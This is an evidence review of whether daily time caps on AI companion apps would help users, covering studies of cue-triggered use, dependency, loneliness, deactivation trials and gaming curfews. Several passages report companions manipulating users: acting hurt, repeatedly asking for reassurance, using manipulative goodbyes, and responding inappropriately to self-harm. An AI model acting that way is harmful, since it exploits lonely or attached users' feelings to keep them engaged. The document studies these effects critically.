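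The 89 percent doesn't measure how much use is deliberate. When the man in the earlier example lies down and opens his companion app, a camera would record that he began the interaction himself, even though the bed and the hour prompted it. Heitmayer and Lahlou describe an urge to check the phone that "seems to occur in an unconscious and almost automatic manner". According to a later LSE article, participants who watched their own videos were often surprised by how frequently they had checked their phones.

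Companion apps seem to fit into the day in a similar way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app daily, for minutes to hours. They often did so in spare moments or when they wanted support, and some routinely used it at lunch or before bed. A rule on notifications would not affect any of these sessions.

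### Does the pull grow while the enjoyment fades?

In Bernheim and Rangel's account, past use also strengthens wanting but not liking. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this for AI relationships.

The researchers changed how strongly the language model Llama 3.1 sought a relationship with the user. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity. Adding it produced a warm companion that showed emotion and talked about itself, and subtracting it produced a cold, formal one. They used the vector at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

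In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (their emotional lives or government policy), and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, then answered questions roughly a month later.

Participants' liking for the warm versions faded slightly over the month. After the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the cold versions had risen and ratings of the warm versions had fallen by only about 3 points.

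The researchers measured wanting by asking participants each Friday how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret the two trends together as early signs of wanting diverging from liking.

That interpretation needs some caution, because sadness when something ends is closer to attachment than to wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, and they may have felt sad about that without having felt an urge to use it on earlier days. The researchers also scheduled the sessions and paid for them, so participants had little chance to start one on impulse, and the trial couldn't show whether a cue would have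 led anyone to use the AI against their own wishes.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and sadness had risen or fallen. Liking fell while sadness rose for 23 percent, which they treat as a signal that dependency is forming. The main analysis counted any change, however small. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The reported odds imply rates of about 25 percent with the warm versions and 21 percent with the cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern would probably have done so even with an AI that avoided relationships. The gap was larger, roughly 27 percent against 18 percent, between people who discussed their emotions with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

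There is better evidence that use builds demand. When asked whether they would seek AI companionship in future, people who had used a warm version of the AI for a month scored about 6 points higher, out of 100, than people who had used a cold one. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. At the end of the main trial, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI instead of just leaving.

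Growing demand fits the cue-triggered model, but it also fits Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which past use makes present use more worthwhile. Falling enjoyment doesn't rule out their theory, because a regular user can enjoy each session less than before and still gain more from having it if going without has become worse. To show sensitisation, researchers would have to present the same cue to light and heavy users and find that it starts more unwanted sessions among the heavy users.

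Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around a dose of 0.5, and was lower at the maximum. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, fairly close to that peak. Gao's model cannot account for this result because its addictive state depends only on the amount of use. An hour with a moderately warm companion may create more attachment than an hour with an effusive one.

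The main trial provides little evidence about very heavy users because only 4 percent of its participants were using AI every day for companionship, social contact or emotional support before it began.

### Signs of addiction in Reddit posts

Heavy users are easier to find online. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They used a language model to pick out 8,207 exchanges in which a user expressed a need and the companion responded. The same model then labelled the companion's role in each exchange and looked for six signs of addiction, adapted from a checklist by the psychologist Mark Griffiths:

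- the companion dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour
- the person uses it to change their mood
- use escalates as attachment grows
- the person feels anxious without it
- it disrupts relationships or goals
- attempts to stop fail

Changing one's mood was the most common sign, appearing in 38 percent of exchanges with romantic companions. Disruption of daily life was more common with companions acting as coaches (25 percent) or guardians (19 percent), which is a little surprising because people tend to worry more about romantic ones.

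The percentages describe posts, not users, and people are more likely to write about a companion when something striking has happened. In one large community, r/CharacterAI, the researchers kept only posts that had scored well with other readers, which strengthened this effect. The labels also contain errors. On a sample of 40 exchanges, the language model agreed with human judges about the signs of addiction 80 percent of the time.

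The checklist is a bigger problem for testing the cue-triggered model. It includes changing one's mood, which people also do when they listen to music after a bad day. In one post, a user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was soon blushing and too distracted to work. The researchers count this as two signs of addiction, although it would also describe many people in the first weeks of a romance. Another user came much closer to wanting without liking, feeling anxious whenever they were away from their AI boyfriend but bad while chatting with him because he wasn't real.

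People often call themselves "addicted" loosely. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans said they were addicted to their phones, but many of them presumably have an ordinary habit that they rarely try to resist. Whether someone accepts the label is therefore weak evidence of whether cues override their wishes.

Failed attempts to stop are the closest of the six signs to what the model describes. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to leave Kindroid, a companion app, but the way its characters waved and moved their mouths when they talked drew him back. But six of the sixteen participants had ended their relationships with a companion, four of them within three months. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run. Many people evidently can stop, and the model would apply mainly to those who try and fail.

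### Other explanations for the same evening

Someone who opens a companion app every night at eleven and talks for two hours could be in a triggered state, but the same pattern would also fit a habit, an attachment or a need for comfort.

#### Habit without compulsion

A person can start a session out of habit, without struggling against an urge. They open the app because they always do at that hour, and would put the phone down if something reminded them that they had meant to sleep. The surprise of Heitmayer and Lahlou's participants suggests that much phone checking is like this. They had checked their phones without noticing, rather than after trying to resist an urge.

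A small interruption could distinguish habit from a triggered state. Researchers could ask people each afternoon whether they want to use the app that night. On a random half of the evenings, the phone would show them their answer and ask for confirmation before opening the app. On nights when they had planned not to use it, people with a habit would mostly cancel, while people in a triggered state would mostly go on. The first group needs only a reminder, but the second might need a limit they can't dismiss.

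Habit may also explain how a session starts but not how long it lasts. A person who opens the app automatically and stays for two hours has had plenty of time to notice what they are doing, so something else must keep them there, perhaps just that they like the conversation.

#### Attachment to a valued partner

De Freitas argues that people form real attachments to AI companions, with the same features as attachments between people: they want to stay close, suffer when separated, turn to the companion for comfort, and may feel more secure in the rest of their lives because of it. The evidence for this added security is the weakest. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. In another, they expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology they were asked about. The only loss they expected to mourn more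 was that of a pet.

On this account, long sessions are to be expected between partners, and distress at losing access is grief. The widow who spends three hours with her companion every evening is the clearest case. An attached user would plan the sessions, turn down a free tool for limiting them, and be content the next day with the time spent, while a user triggered by cues would often exceed the plan and regret it. Grief over a lost companion doesn't show which kind of user someone is, since a person can love a companion and still stay up with it later than they meant to.

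Attachment can also give a company a way to pressure users. De Freitas points out that companions can seem to need care as well as give it, so leaving feels like abandoning someone. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said good morning to her companion and told him that she loved him, and he would then ask repeatedly whether she really did. She kept reassuring him. Time spent this way is hard to classify because she might not choose it if the app stopped acting hurt, yet it doesn't come from mispredicting how much she would enjoy it.

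Accurate information may not be enough to remove the pressure. Another participant said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but she still moved him deeply. A better test would remove the companion's displays of distress for some users and change nothing else. If those users then spent less time on the app and were glad of it, pressure had been keeping them there. If their use stayed the same, they probably valued the relationship itself. De Freitas predicts that appeals to care will delay attached users more than others. The experiment with Jessie couldn't test this, because its participants had no relationship to protect, and guilt did not measurably contribute to their staying.

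#### Relief of distress

Loneliness is a plausible cue, but it is also a good reason to talk to someone. De Freitas reports experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. A person who feels lonely every evening could therefore use the app every evening and be just as lonely the next day. Such heavy use may be a poor long-term solution, but it isn't a mistake in the model's sense if the person gets what they expected each time.

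To help tell relief from a triggered mistake, researchers could ask people before a session how much better they expect to feel, and afterwards how much better they do feel. Forecasts that stay too high after months of use would be evidence for Bernheim and Rangel's theory, while accurate forecasts would support the relief explanation. This comparison would be especially useful for long-term users, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial the improvement in mood after talking to a warm version of the AI shrank over the month.

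A person who uses the app for relief should also use it less on an evening when a friend calls, because the call offers comfort. If bedtime alone triggers the use, the call should make little difference.

### Which use fits the model

The man in bed on Tuesday night fits the model well if he had planned to sleep and regrets the session in the morning. The user who couldn't stay off Kindroid may fit it too. Such accounts make it likely that cues sometimes lead people to use companion apps against their wishes, but they don't show how often. Planned conversations with a valued companion don't fit, however long, and neither do visits to collect a reward. The extra minute after a manipulative goodbye is unwanted, but past use doesn't seem to cause it.

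The largest untested group is people who drift into long sessions when they are tired, bored or lonely. They matter most for the argument about caps because no notification rule would help them. A cap could help them if cues are making them use the app against their wishes, but it could hurt them if they are getting comfort they can't find elsewhere. It is also unknown whether cues gain strength over months of use, as the model requires.

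A fairly simple study could answer much of this. Each morning, researchers would ask several hundred heavy users how long they planned to spend on the app that day and whether they were glad of the previous day's use. The app's logs would show when each session started, how long it lasted and whether a notification came first. At the start of some sessions, users would also answer a short question about their mood. Researchers would count a session as triggered if it followed a recognisable cue, went beyond the time planned that morning and left the person regretful the next day. If the model is right, such sessions should become more common as a person's use builds up. The same data would show how long these sessions last, and so whether a cap of two or three hours would ever interrupt them.

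## Whether heavy use harms users, and where a safe cap would lie

Gao's theorem also assumes that past use, however it began, makes people's later days worse, and that beyond some daily amount, more use adds nothing to that day. Researchers have tested the first assumption in experiments and long surveys, mostly with people who use AI for only a few minutes a day, but they have barely studied the second.

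### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for harm by taking AI away from people who already used it. The experiment ran between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

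Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than among the controls. A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (by 0.10). Their emotional state and general well-being did not measurably change. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

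Among those who finished the trial, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of the controls complied fully. Incomplete compliance usually makes a measured effect smaller than the true one. Dropout is a bigger concern, because 26 percent of the controls left before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. The two-week group had more reason to stay, since its members could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the controls could earn less than $6. An analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew their group assignment, which may have influenced how lonely they said they felt.

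The trial is better evidence about AI in general than about companion apps. Most participants (84 percent) used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected involved relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI had been replacing small exchanges with other people. About 8 percent of the two-week group's written comments mentioned turning to friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A cap on companion apps would not affect people who replace such exchanges with a general assistant, for example by asking ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother.

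The trial also tested stopping completely rather than cutting down. If AI harms users by replacing a few short conversations a day, a cap that removes a user's third hour might not bring any of those conversations back. Participants benefited more from stopping if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not if they had used AI for more time each day.

That pattern doesn't fit Gao's example well. In that example, most of the addictive state fades within a week or two, so after a month of steady use only the daily amount matters. Everyone in the trial had used ChatGPT for at least a month, so daily time should have mattered and account age should not have. If the state faded much more slowly, both would matter. However, participants estimated their own daily time, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a real link.

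### Experiments that add a few minutes a day

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can compare versions of it but can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

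The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. People assigned to use voice initially seemed less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to use text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but somewhat less emotional dependence than open-ended ones.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the four weeks. But participants chose how much to use it rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so the trial doesn't show that heavier use caused these outcomes. Someone whose flatmate moved out in the first week, for example, might have both become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. "Heavy" is also relative here, since the average participant used ChatGPT for just over 5 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged about 28.

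*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined this trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The researchers linked very high use, such as that of the top tenth of users, to signs of emotional dependence and less contact with other people. A small group of users accounted for much of the emotional conversation. But in their survey of over 4,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, the heaviest users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, so many heavy users of a general chatbot are evidently not using it as a companion.

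In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks, and checked daily screenshots to make sure they did. The 155 people who finished the study did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. The Replika group had a stronger wish for someone to talk to after one week and after two, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

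Guingrich and Graziano's study had only 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so a simple comparison would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. The effect on loneliness in the deactivation trial was less than a quarter of that size. Guingrich and Graziano's result therefore rules out a large average effect of ten minutes a day with Replika, but not a small one.

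Kirk and colleagues had many more participants and could measure smaller differences. After a month of short weekday conversations, people who talked to a warm AI had almost exactly the same emotional health as people who talked to a cold one, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations. Talking about emotions left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than talking about politics.

That gap may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm. People who discussed their emotions with the AI for a month ended up about as well as people who had used it only once, while those who discussed politics ended up slightly better. Kirk and colleagues call this a possible opportunity cost. They did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session, so other differences between the groups could explain these results.

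On average, a few minutes of use a day for a month seems to do little lasting harm. But a person who talks to a companion for three hours every evening gets more exposure in a week than most of the study's participants got in total, so researchers can't simply extrapolate the results to that level of use.

### Following users for a year

Longer surveys include heavier users, but those users chose their own level of use. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. More intense use at the start predicted continued intense use, which was associated with lower well-being. The combined effect was small. A user who started one standard deviation above average in intensity would be expected to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through this path.

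Time with other people explained much of the link between more intense use and lower well-being. More intense users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured well-being, so some people may have become unhappy first, then withdrawn from their friends and talked to chatbots more.

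Many participants also dropped out, often because they had left the platform where the researchers recruited them. More intense users were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the people whose outcomes matter most for setting a cap. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment can't reveal what happened to people who never answered the second survey.

Repeated surveys can help show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. The study suggests that lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result. The researchers suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI replace more rewarding ones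 with people.

If loneliness and heavy use each increase the other, a simple comparison of heavy and light users exaggerates the harm, because some heavy users were lonely before they began. The cycle could still harm users, because an evening with the app could leave someone slightly lonelier the next month and so more likely to use it again. This would be somewhat like Gao's addictive state, although the person could still be choosing each session deliberately.

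*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that, in a single survey, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being, and the gap was wider among those who used them more intensely. Harm from accumulated use would produce this pattern, but so would people who were already unhappy seeking out more company.

### What companions do for lonely people

Some studies also find benefits, mostly over hours or weeks. These include the short experiments on loneliness and a six-week study, described by De Freitas, in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with those not given one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, talking to a warm AI left people's mood 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than talking to a cold one.

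In another experiment in De Freitas's review, however, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. A human peer also may not be a realistic alternative for someone with nobody to text.

Very lonely people may gain the most from AI companions, but the evidence conflicts. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher well-being, and the link was strongest among the very lonely. The same article cites other studies that linked intensive companion use to lower well-being among people with little human support. A cap could therefore help or harm isolated users more than any other group.

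Users may also benefit without being cured of loneliness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more the relationship met the person's need for care and belonging. But loneliness was only weakly related to the type of bond.

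These findings can be consistent, because an hour with a companion app may comfort someone that evening, while a year of such evenings may leave them with fewer friends. Gao's model counts the comfort towards the immediate benefit and the lost friendships as harm from past use. Short experiments mostly measure the immediate benefit, while year-long surveys are meant to measure the harm from past use. A fair test of a cap would have to measure both in the same people.

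### Is there evidence for one hour, or two?

None of these studies assigned people to one hour or two hours a day, and most involved much less.

| Study | Amount of use | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | At least 15 minutes a day before the trial | Two weeks without AI, against one day | Less lonely after two weeks; daily time made no difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 5 minutes a day on average, 28 at most | Heavier and lighter users | Heavier users lonelier, but they chose their own amount |
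| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No detectable difference in loneliness |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Warm and cold versions of an AI | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |
| Sahandi and Banks | 47 minutes a day on average | Closer and more distant bonds | Need for belonging better met; loneliness hardly differed |

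Kirk and colleagues report a "dose-response" curve in which the dose is the AI's warmth, not minutes of use. *Living with AI Companions* measures how far chatbots have become part of everyday life, which also cannot be converted into hours.

The average of 47 minutes a day comes from participants' own estimate of 5.5 hours a week. A two-hour daily cap allows 14 hours a week, so it would probably not restrict the average participant much. But use varied widely, and the heaviest users could be far above the cap.

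Even an accurate curve relating minutes of use to loneliness would not show where Gao's threshold lies, because the threshold concerns what people gain on the same day. If every minute with a companion made someone slightly lonelier the next year, three hours could still be the best amount for today. Another person might get everything they want from an app in twenty minutes and suffer no lasting harm from staying for five hours.

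To find the threshold, researchers would have to measure what each extra half-hour is worth to the user. They could interrupt sessions at random and ask how much money the user would accept to stop for the day. A low price would suggest the user had little more to gain from continuing. A high price could mean that the conversation was valuable or that the user was in a triggered state, so researchers would also have to ask the next morning which parts of the session had been worth the time. To measure lasting harm, they could randomly assign heavy users to different caps for several months.

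### Two users under one cap

People's best amounts may differ so much that no single cap suits them. Suppose a student's best day includes 30 minutes with a companion app. The widow from the earlier example sees few people, and her best day includes three hours. Let the value of today's use be

$$2bq-q^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of half-hours used and $b$ is the best number for that person, 1 for the student and 6 for the widow. As in Gao's model, triggered use runs to the cap. The numbers are invented, and they leave out later harm for now.

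| Cap | Student, chosen day | Student, triggered day | Widow, chosen day | Widow, triggered day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 hours | 1 | −8 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 hours | 1 | −24 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 hours | 1 | −80 | 36 | 20 |

If a cue triggers the student on one day in five, her average under the two-hour cap is −0.8 a day. That is much better than −15.2 under a five-hour cap, but she would still be better off without the app.

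Under a two-hour cap, the widow loses 4 units every day that she would have chosen to talk for three hours. She would be better off than under a five-hour cap only if cues triggered her more than one day in four. A three-hour cap would protect her from the same lapses without cutting into the time she wants, so lowering the cap from three hours to two never benefits her.

Three hours is the lowest cap that the theorem guarantees will hurt neither the student nor the widow. Under that cap, the student's average falls to −4 a day. A 30-minute cap would be ideal for her but would take away 25 of the widow's 36 units. A two-hour compromise would make one person better off and the other worse off, which the theorem was designed to avoid.

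Counting later harm doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for a two-hour cap. If each half-hour did the widow 4 units of later harm and she knew it, she would stop at two hours without a cap. A cap would improve her chosen days only if she underestimated the harm, for example because she didn't notice that she was gradually losing touch with people. Better information could also correct that mistake.

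How much heavy use harms someone depends on what else they could do with the time. Some people in the deactivation trial turned to friends and colleagues, but other users may have no one to turn to. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of people aged 60 and over in Guangzhou, was designed partly to test whether human contact changes the link between companion use and loneliness. The paper also warns against equating frequent use with dependence.

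### The cost of being cut off

Stopping a conversation could itself do harm. The closest evidence comes from cases where companies changed or withdrew companions people were already using. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For the 19 events with enough data, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. They used three unrelated communities to account for wider trends in posting.

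After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 percent, and the odds that it expressed stress by 6 percent. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11.5 percent, although the margin of error included no change. If 1 post in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1 in 100 would afterward.

Reactions were worse when a change took away something the relationship depended on. The immediate rise in loneliness was also larger when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version for a while. Advance notice did not clearly change the immediate reaction. But Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were strongly attached.

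Do and colleagues counted only changes that had already caused a documented negative reaction, except when people lost access entirely, so their list may overrepresent the most upsetting changes. They also measured language in online communities, not the mental health of individuals. After a popular companion disappears, more of the people who are upset may post while contented ones stay silent.

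A daily cap is also milder than most of these events, because the companion is still there the next day. Seven of the 30 events restricted how much people could talk or how much of the conversation they could keep. They include Character.AI's two-hour daily limit for users under 18, which the company followed with a ban on open-ended chat for that group. The researchers judged that four of the seven took away something the relationship depended on and three did not. They did not report separate effects for time limits.

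Some of the distress might fade as people got used to a cap. After the average event, stress declined by about 0.4 percent a day relative to its earlier trend, which would cancel the initial rise in roughly two weeks. Unlike these events, a cap stops people again every day. De Freitas notes that people can become anxious and seek more reassurance when someone they are attached to is not reliably available. A cap could have this effect if it often ended conversations without warning, but a stop that users could see coming might feel more routine.

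### A cap reached in a crisis

The most serious case is a person in crisis who has already reached the limit. Suppose the widow uses up her two hours by 9:00 p.m. and learns at 9:30 that her sister has died. She has lost her usual source of comfort for the night. This may happen more often than by chance, because people who turn to a companion when distressed will use up their time sooner on bad days.

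It isn't clear how much protection users would lose under a cap. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. De Freitas also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression and thoughts of self-harm. Cutting off a conversation could take away someone's main support or stop an app from making things worse.

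A defender of caps could reply that an app should lift the limit when it detects a crisis. State laws on companion chatbots already require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, so companies need some way to recognise these users. False alarms would weaken the cap only slightly. Suppose one capped session in a thousand involves a crisis, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the others. In 100,000 capped sessions, it would lift the limit in 90 of the 100 crisis sessions and about 2,000 of the others, so the cap would still stop 98 percent of ordinary sessions.

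The detector would also miss ten people in crisis, and the app would cut them off. A person who has just lost a sister may not say anything that sounds like an emergency. Users would learn which words keep the conversation going, and someone in a triggered state would have a strong reason to use them. If low mood is a common cue, the exemption would apply on many of the evenings when the cap was meant to help. The exemption could also teach people to describe their feelings as worse than they are.

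With a wind-down period, the app doesn't need to detect anything. It could give notice after an hour and 45 minutes and use the last 15 minutes to bring the conversation to a close. This doesn't weaken the cap if those minutes count towards the two hours. But it helps only people who are still talking when the notice appears, so it wouldn't help the widow at half past nine.

The app could instead let every user claim fifteen extra minutes a day without giving a reason. Triggered users would presumably always take them, so their real limit would be two and a quarter hours. The extra time would do little harm to people whose best amount is near two hours. It would give the widow a short conversation after the bad news, though perhaps not enough for the night. The app could also let users reach a human helpline after the limit, but she might not want to call a stranger.

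## Whether a cap would work in practice

Wind-downs and spare minutes make a cap gentler, but they matter only if the cap stops people. Gao's theorem assumes that triggered use ends at the cap, that companies don't respond with stronger cues, and that each day has at most one trigger. No published study seems to have tested these assumptions on a companion app. The closest evidence comes from limits on video games, social media and online betting.

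### China's limits on gaming

In November 2019, China began requiring online games to shut minors out after 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. Since September 2021, minors have been able to play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players register with an official identity document, and games log minors out automatically at the limit.

The largest study of China's playtime rules found no fall in heavy play. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion Chinese player profiles in the 11 weeks before and the 11 weeks after the 2019 rule. They counted play as heavy if a profile logged more than four hours a day on six days of the week. The share of heavy-play profiles rose from 0.77 percent to 0.88 percent. Several other countries,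 including Poland and Sweden, had larger rises over the same weeks, so the researchers don't think the rule backfired. Heavy play didn't fall after the stricter 2021 rule either.

However, the study can't show whether minors played less, because the data don't include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the study, stopping all of them would have reduced heavy play only from 0.77 to 0.72 percent. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play as meaningful, which a rule that applied to so few players could hardly have produced. The games also came mostly from small companies, which may enforce the rule less strictly than Tencent.

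Surveys that record age suggest that minors did play less. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national survey to compare minors with young adults before and after the 2021 rule. Minors' gaming and total internet use fell sharply, but their grades did not detectably improve, and there were hints that their mental well-being declined. In a working-paper version, Wang estimates that high-school students under 18 cut their internet use by 56 minutes a day, or about 21 percent, relative to older students. The share who played games at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58 percent.

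The 56-minute fall may overstate the rule's effect. Wang calculates that full compliance would have cut a typical student's gaming by about 48 minutes a day, and about a third of minors reportedly got around the rule by using a parent's account. Either students also cut back on other online activities, or something besides the rule reduced their use. In other versions of the analysis, the fall was as small as 42 minutes.

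*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) followed 459 rural adolescents for a year. Weekly gaming fell from 3.5 hours to 2.6 among those who scored as addicted to their phones at the start, and from 2.7 to 2.4 among the rest. The study had no comparison group that was exempt from the policy. People with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, so some of the improvement in the first group would probably have happened anyway.

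It is less clear what young people did with the time. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang tracked the revenue of 791 popular iPhone apps. Revenue from games rated for ages 9 and over fell by about 12 percent, while revenue from book apps rose by about 23 percent. Revenue from social media apps also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance in the main comparison. Revenue is a poor measure of time, because a teenager can watch short videos for hours without paying. One mother quoted in The China Project's *After video game ban, Chinese kids turn to Douyin and livestreaming gamers* said her 16-year-old had done just that. A father said his son now watched other people play.

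Companies that run online games or companion apps can end a session from their own servers. But many popular Chinese games are played in teams, so a limit on all minors also logs out a player's friends, which makes it less attractive to keep playing on a borrowed account. A companion is available whenever the user can log in, so companion app users may have more reason to evade a limit.

Evading a cap may take no effort. The short-video platforms Douyin and Kwai have a protective "Youth Mode", but *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports that most minors watch the standard feed instead. China's rules for companion apps also put their time controls in a minors' mode, so the controls don't limit a teenager whom the app treats as an adult.

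The Chinese research provides little evidence about adults. The closest is an estimate by the economists Barwick and Chen that extending the three-hour weekly gaming limit to college students would raise their starting wages by 0.9 percent. They projected this from data on students' phone use and did not test it in a trial. Part of the harm in their data falls on roommates, whom heavy users disturb and influence. Gao's theorem covers only the user's own welfare, so harm to others would be a separate argument for a cap.

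### South Korea's midnight ban

In November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Companies that broke the rule risked fines of up to 10 million won (about $8,500) or prison terms of up to two years for those responsible, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korea plans to abolish gaming curfew*.

The ban had almost no effect on average internet use. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) compared students aged 15 or below with older students, using about 244,000 survey responses from 2011 to 2015. Daily internet use among the younger group fell by 3.6 minutes relative to the older group in 2012 and by 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Internet addiction and hours of sleep did not change. *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing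 juvenile online game after midnight*, which used only 2011 and 2012 data, reports 1.5 minutes more sleep and slightly less addiction, but also a slightly higher chance of being a heavy internet user.

The average may hide a larger effect on a few children. Most children under 16 were probably not playing computer games after midnight, so the ban would not have changed what they did. An average fall of 3.6 minutes could mean a fall of an hour and a half for 4 percent of the children and no change for the rest. But those 4 percent should then have slept more, unless they did something else online.

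South Korea's government announced in 2021 that it would repeal its midnight gaming curfew for under-16s. The ministries responsible said that many children now played mobile games, which the curfew didn't cover, and mostly used the internet for videos and social media (Bahk, 2021, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). A system that lets minors or their parents choose permitted hours remained in place. *South Korea Ends Midnight Gaming Curfew for Under 16s* (Niche Gamer) reports that its take-up ranged from 1 to 28 percent across 40 games, so in most cases nobody had set a limit.

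Unlike a daily cap, a curfew restricts when people use an app rather than how much. For the man who talks to his companion app in bed, a midnight curfew would work better than a two-hour cap because it would end his Tuesday session after an hour without restricting his use on Saturday afternoon. But the Korean experience suggests that a rule must also cover whatever he might switch to. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would leave him free to talk to a general-purpose chatbot.

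### People who agree to a limit

Trials of reduced social media use are better designed than studies of national rules because researchers can randomly assign who cuts down. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten trials with 1,491 participants, some of whom limited their use while others stopped. Depressive symptoms fell by 0.25 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile for symptoms to about the 40th. The true effect could plausibly be between 0.10 and 0.41, and results differed considerably between trials.

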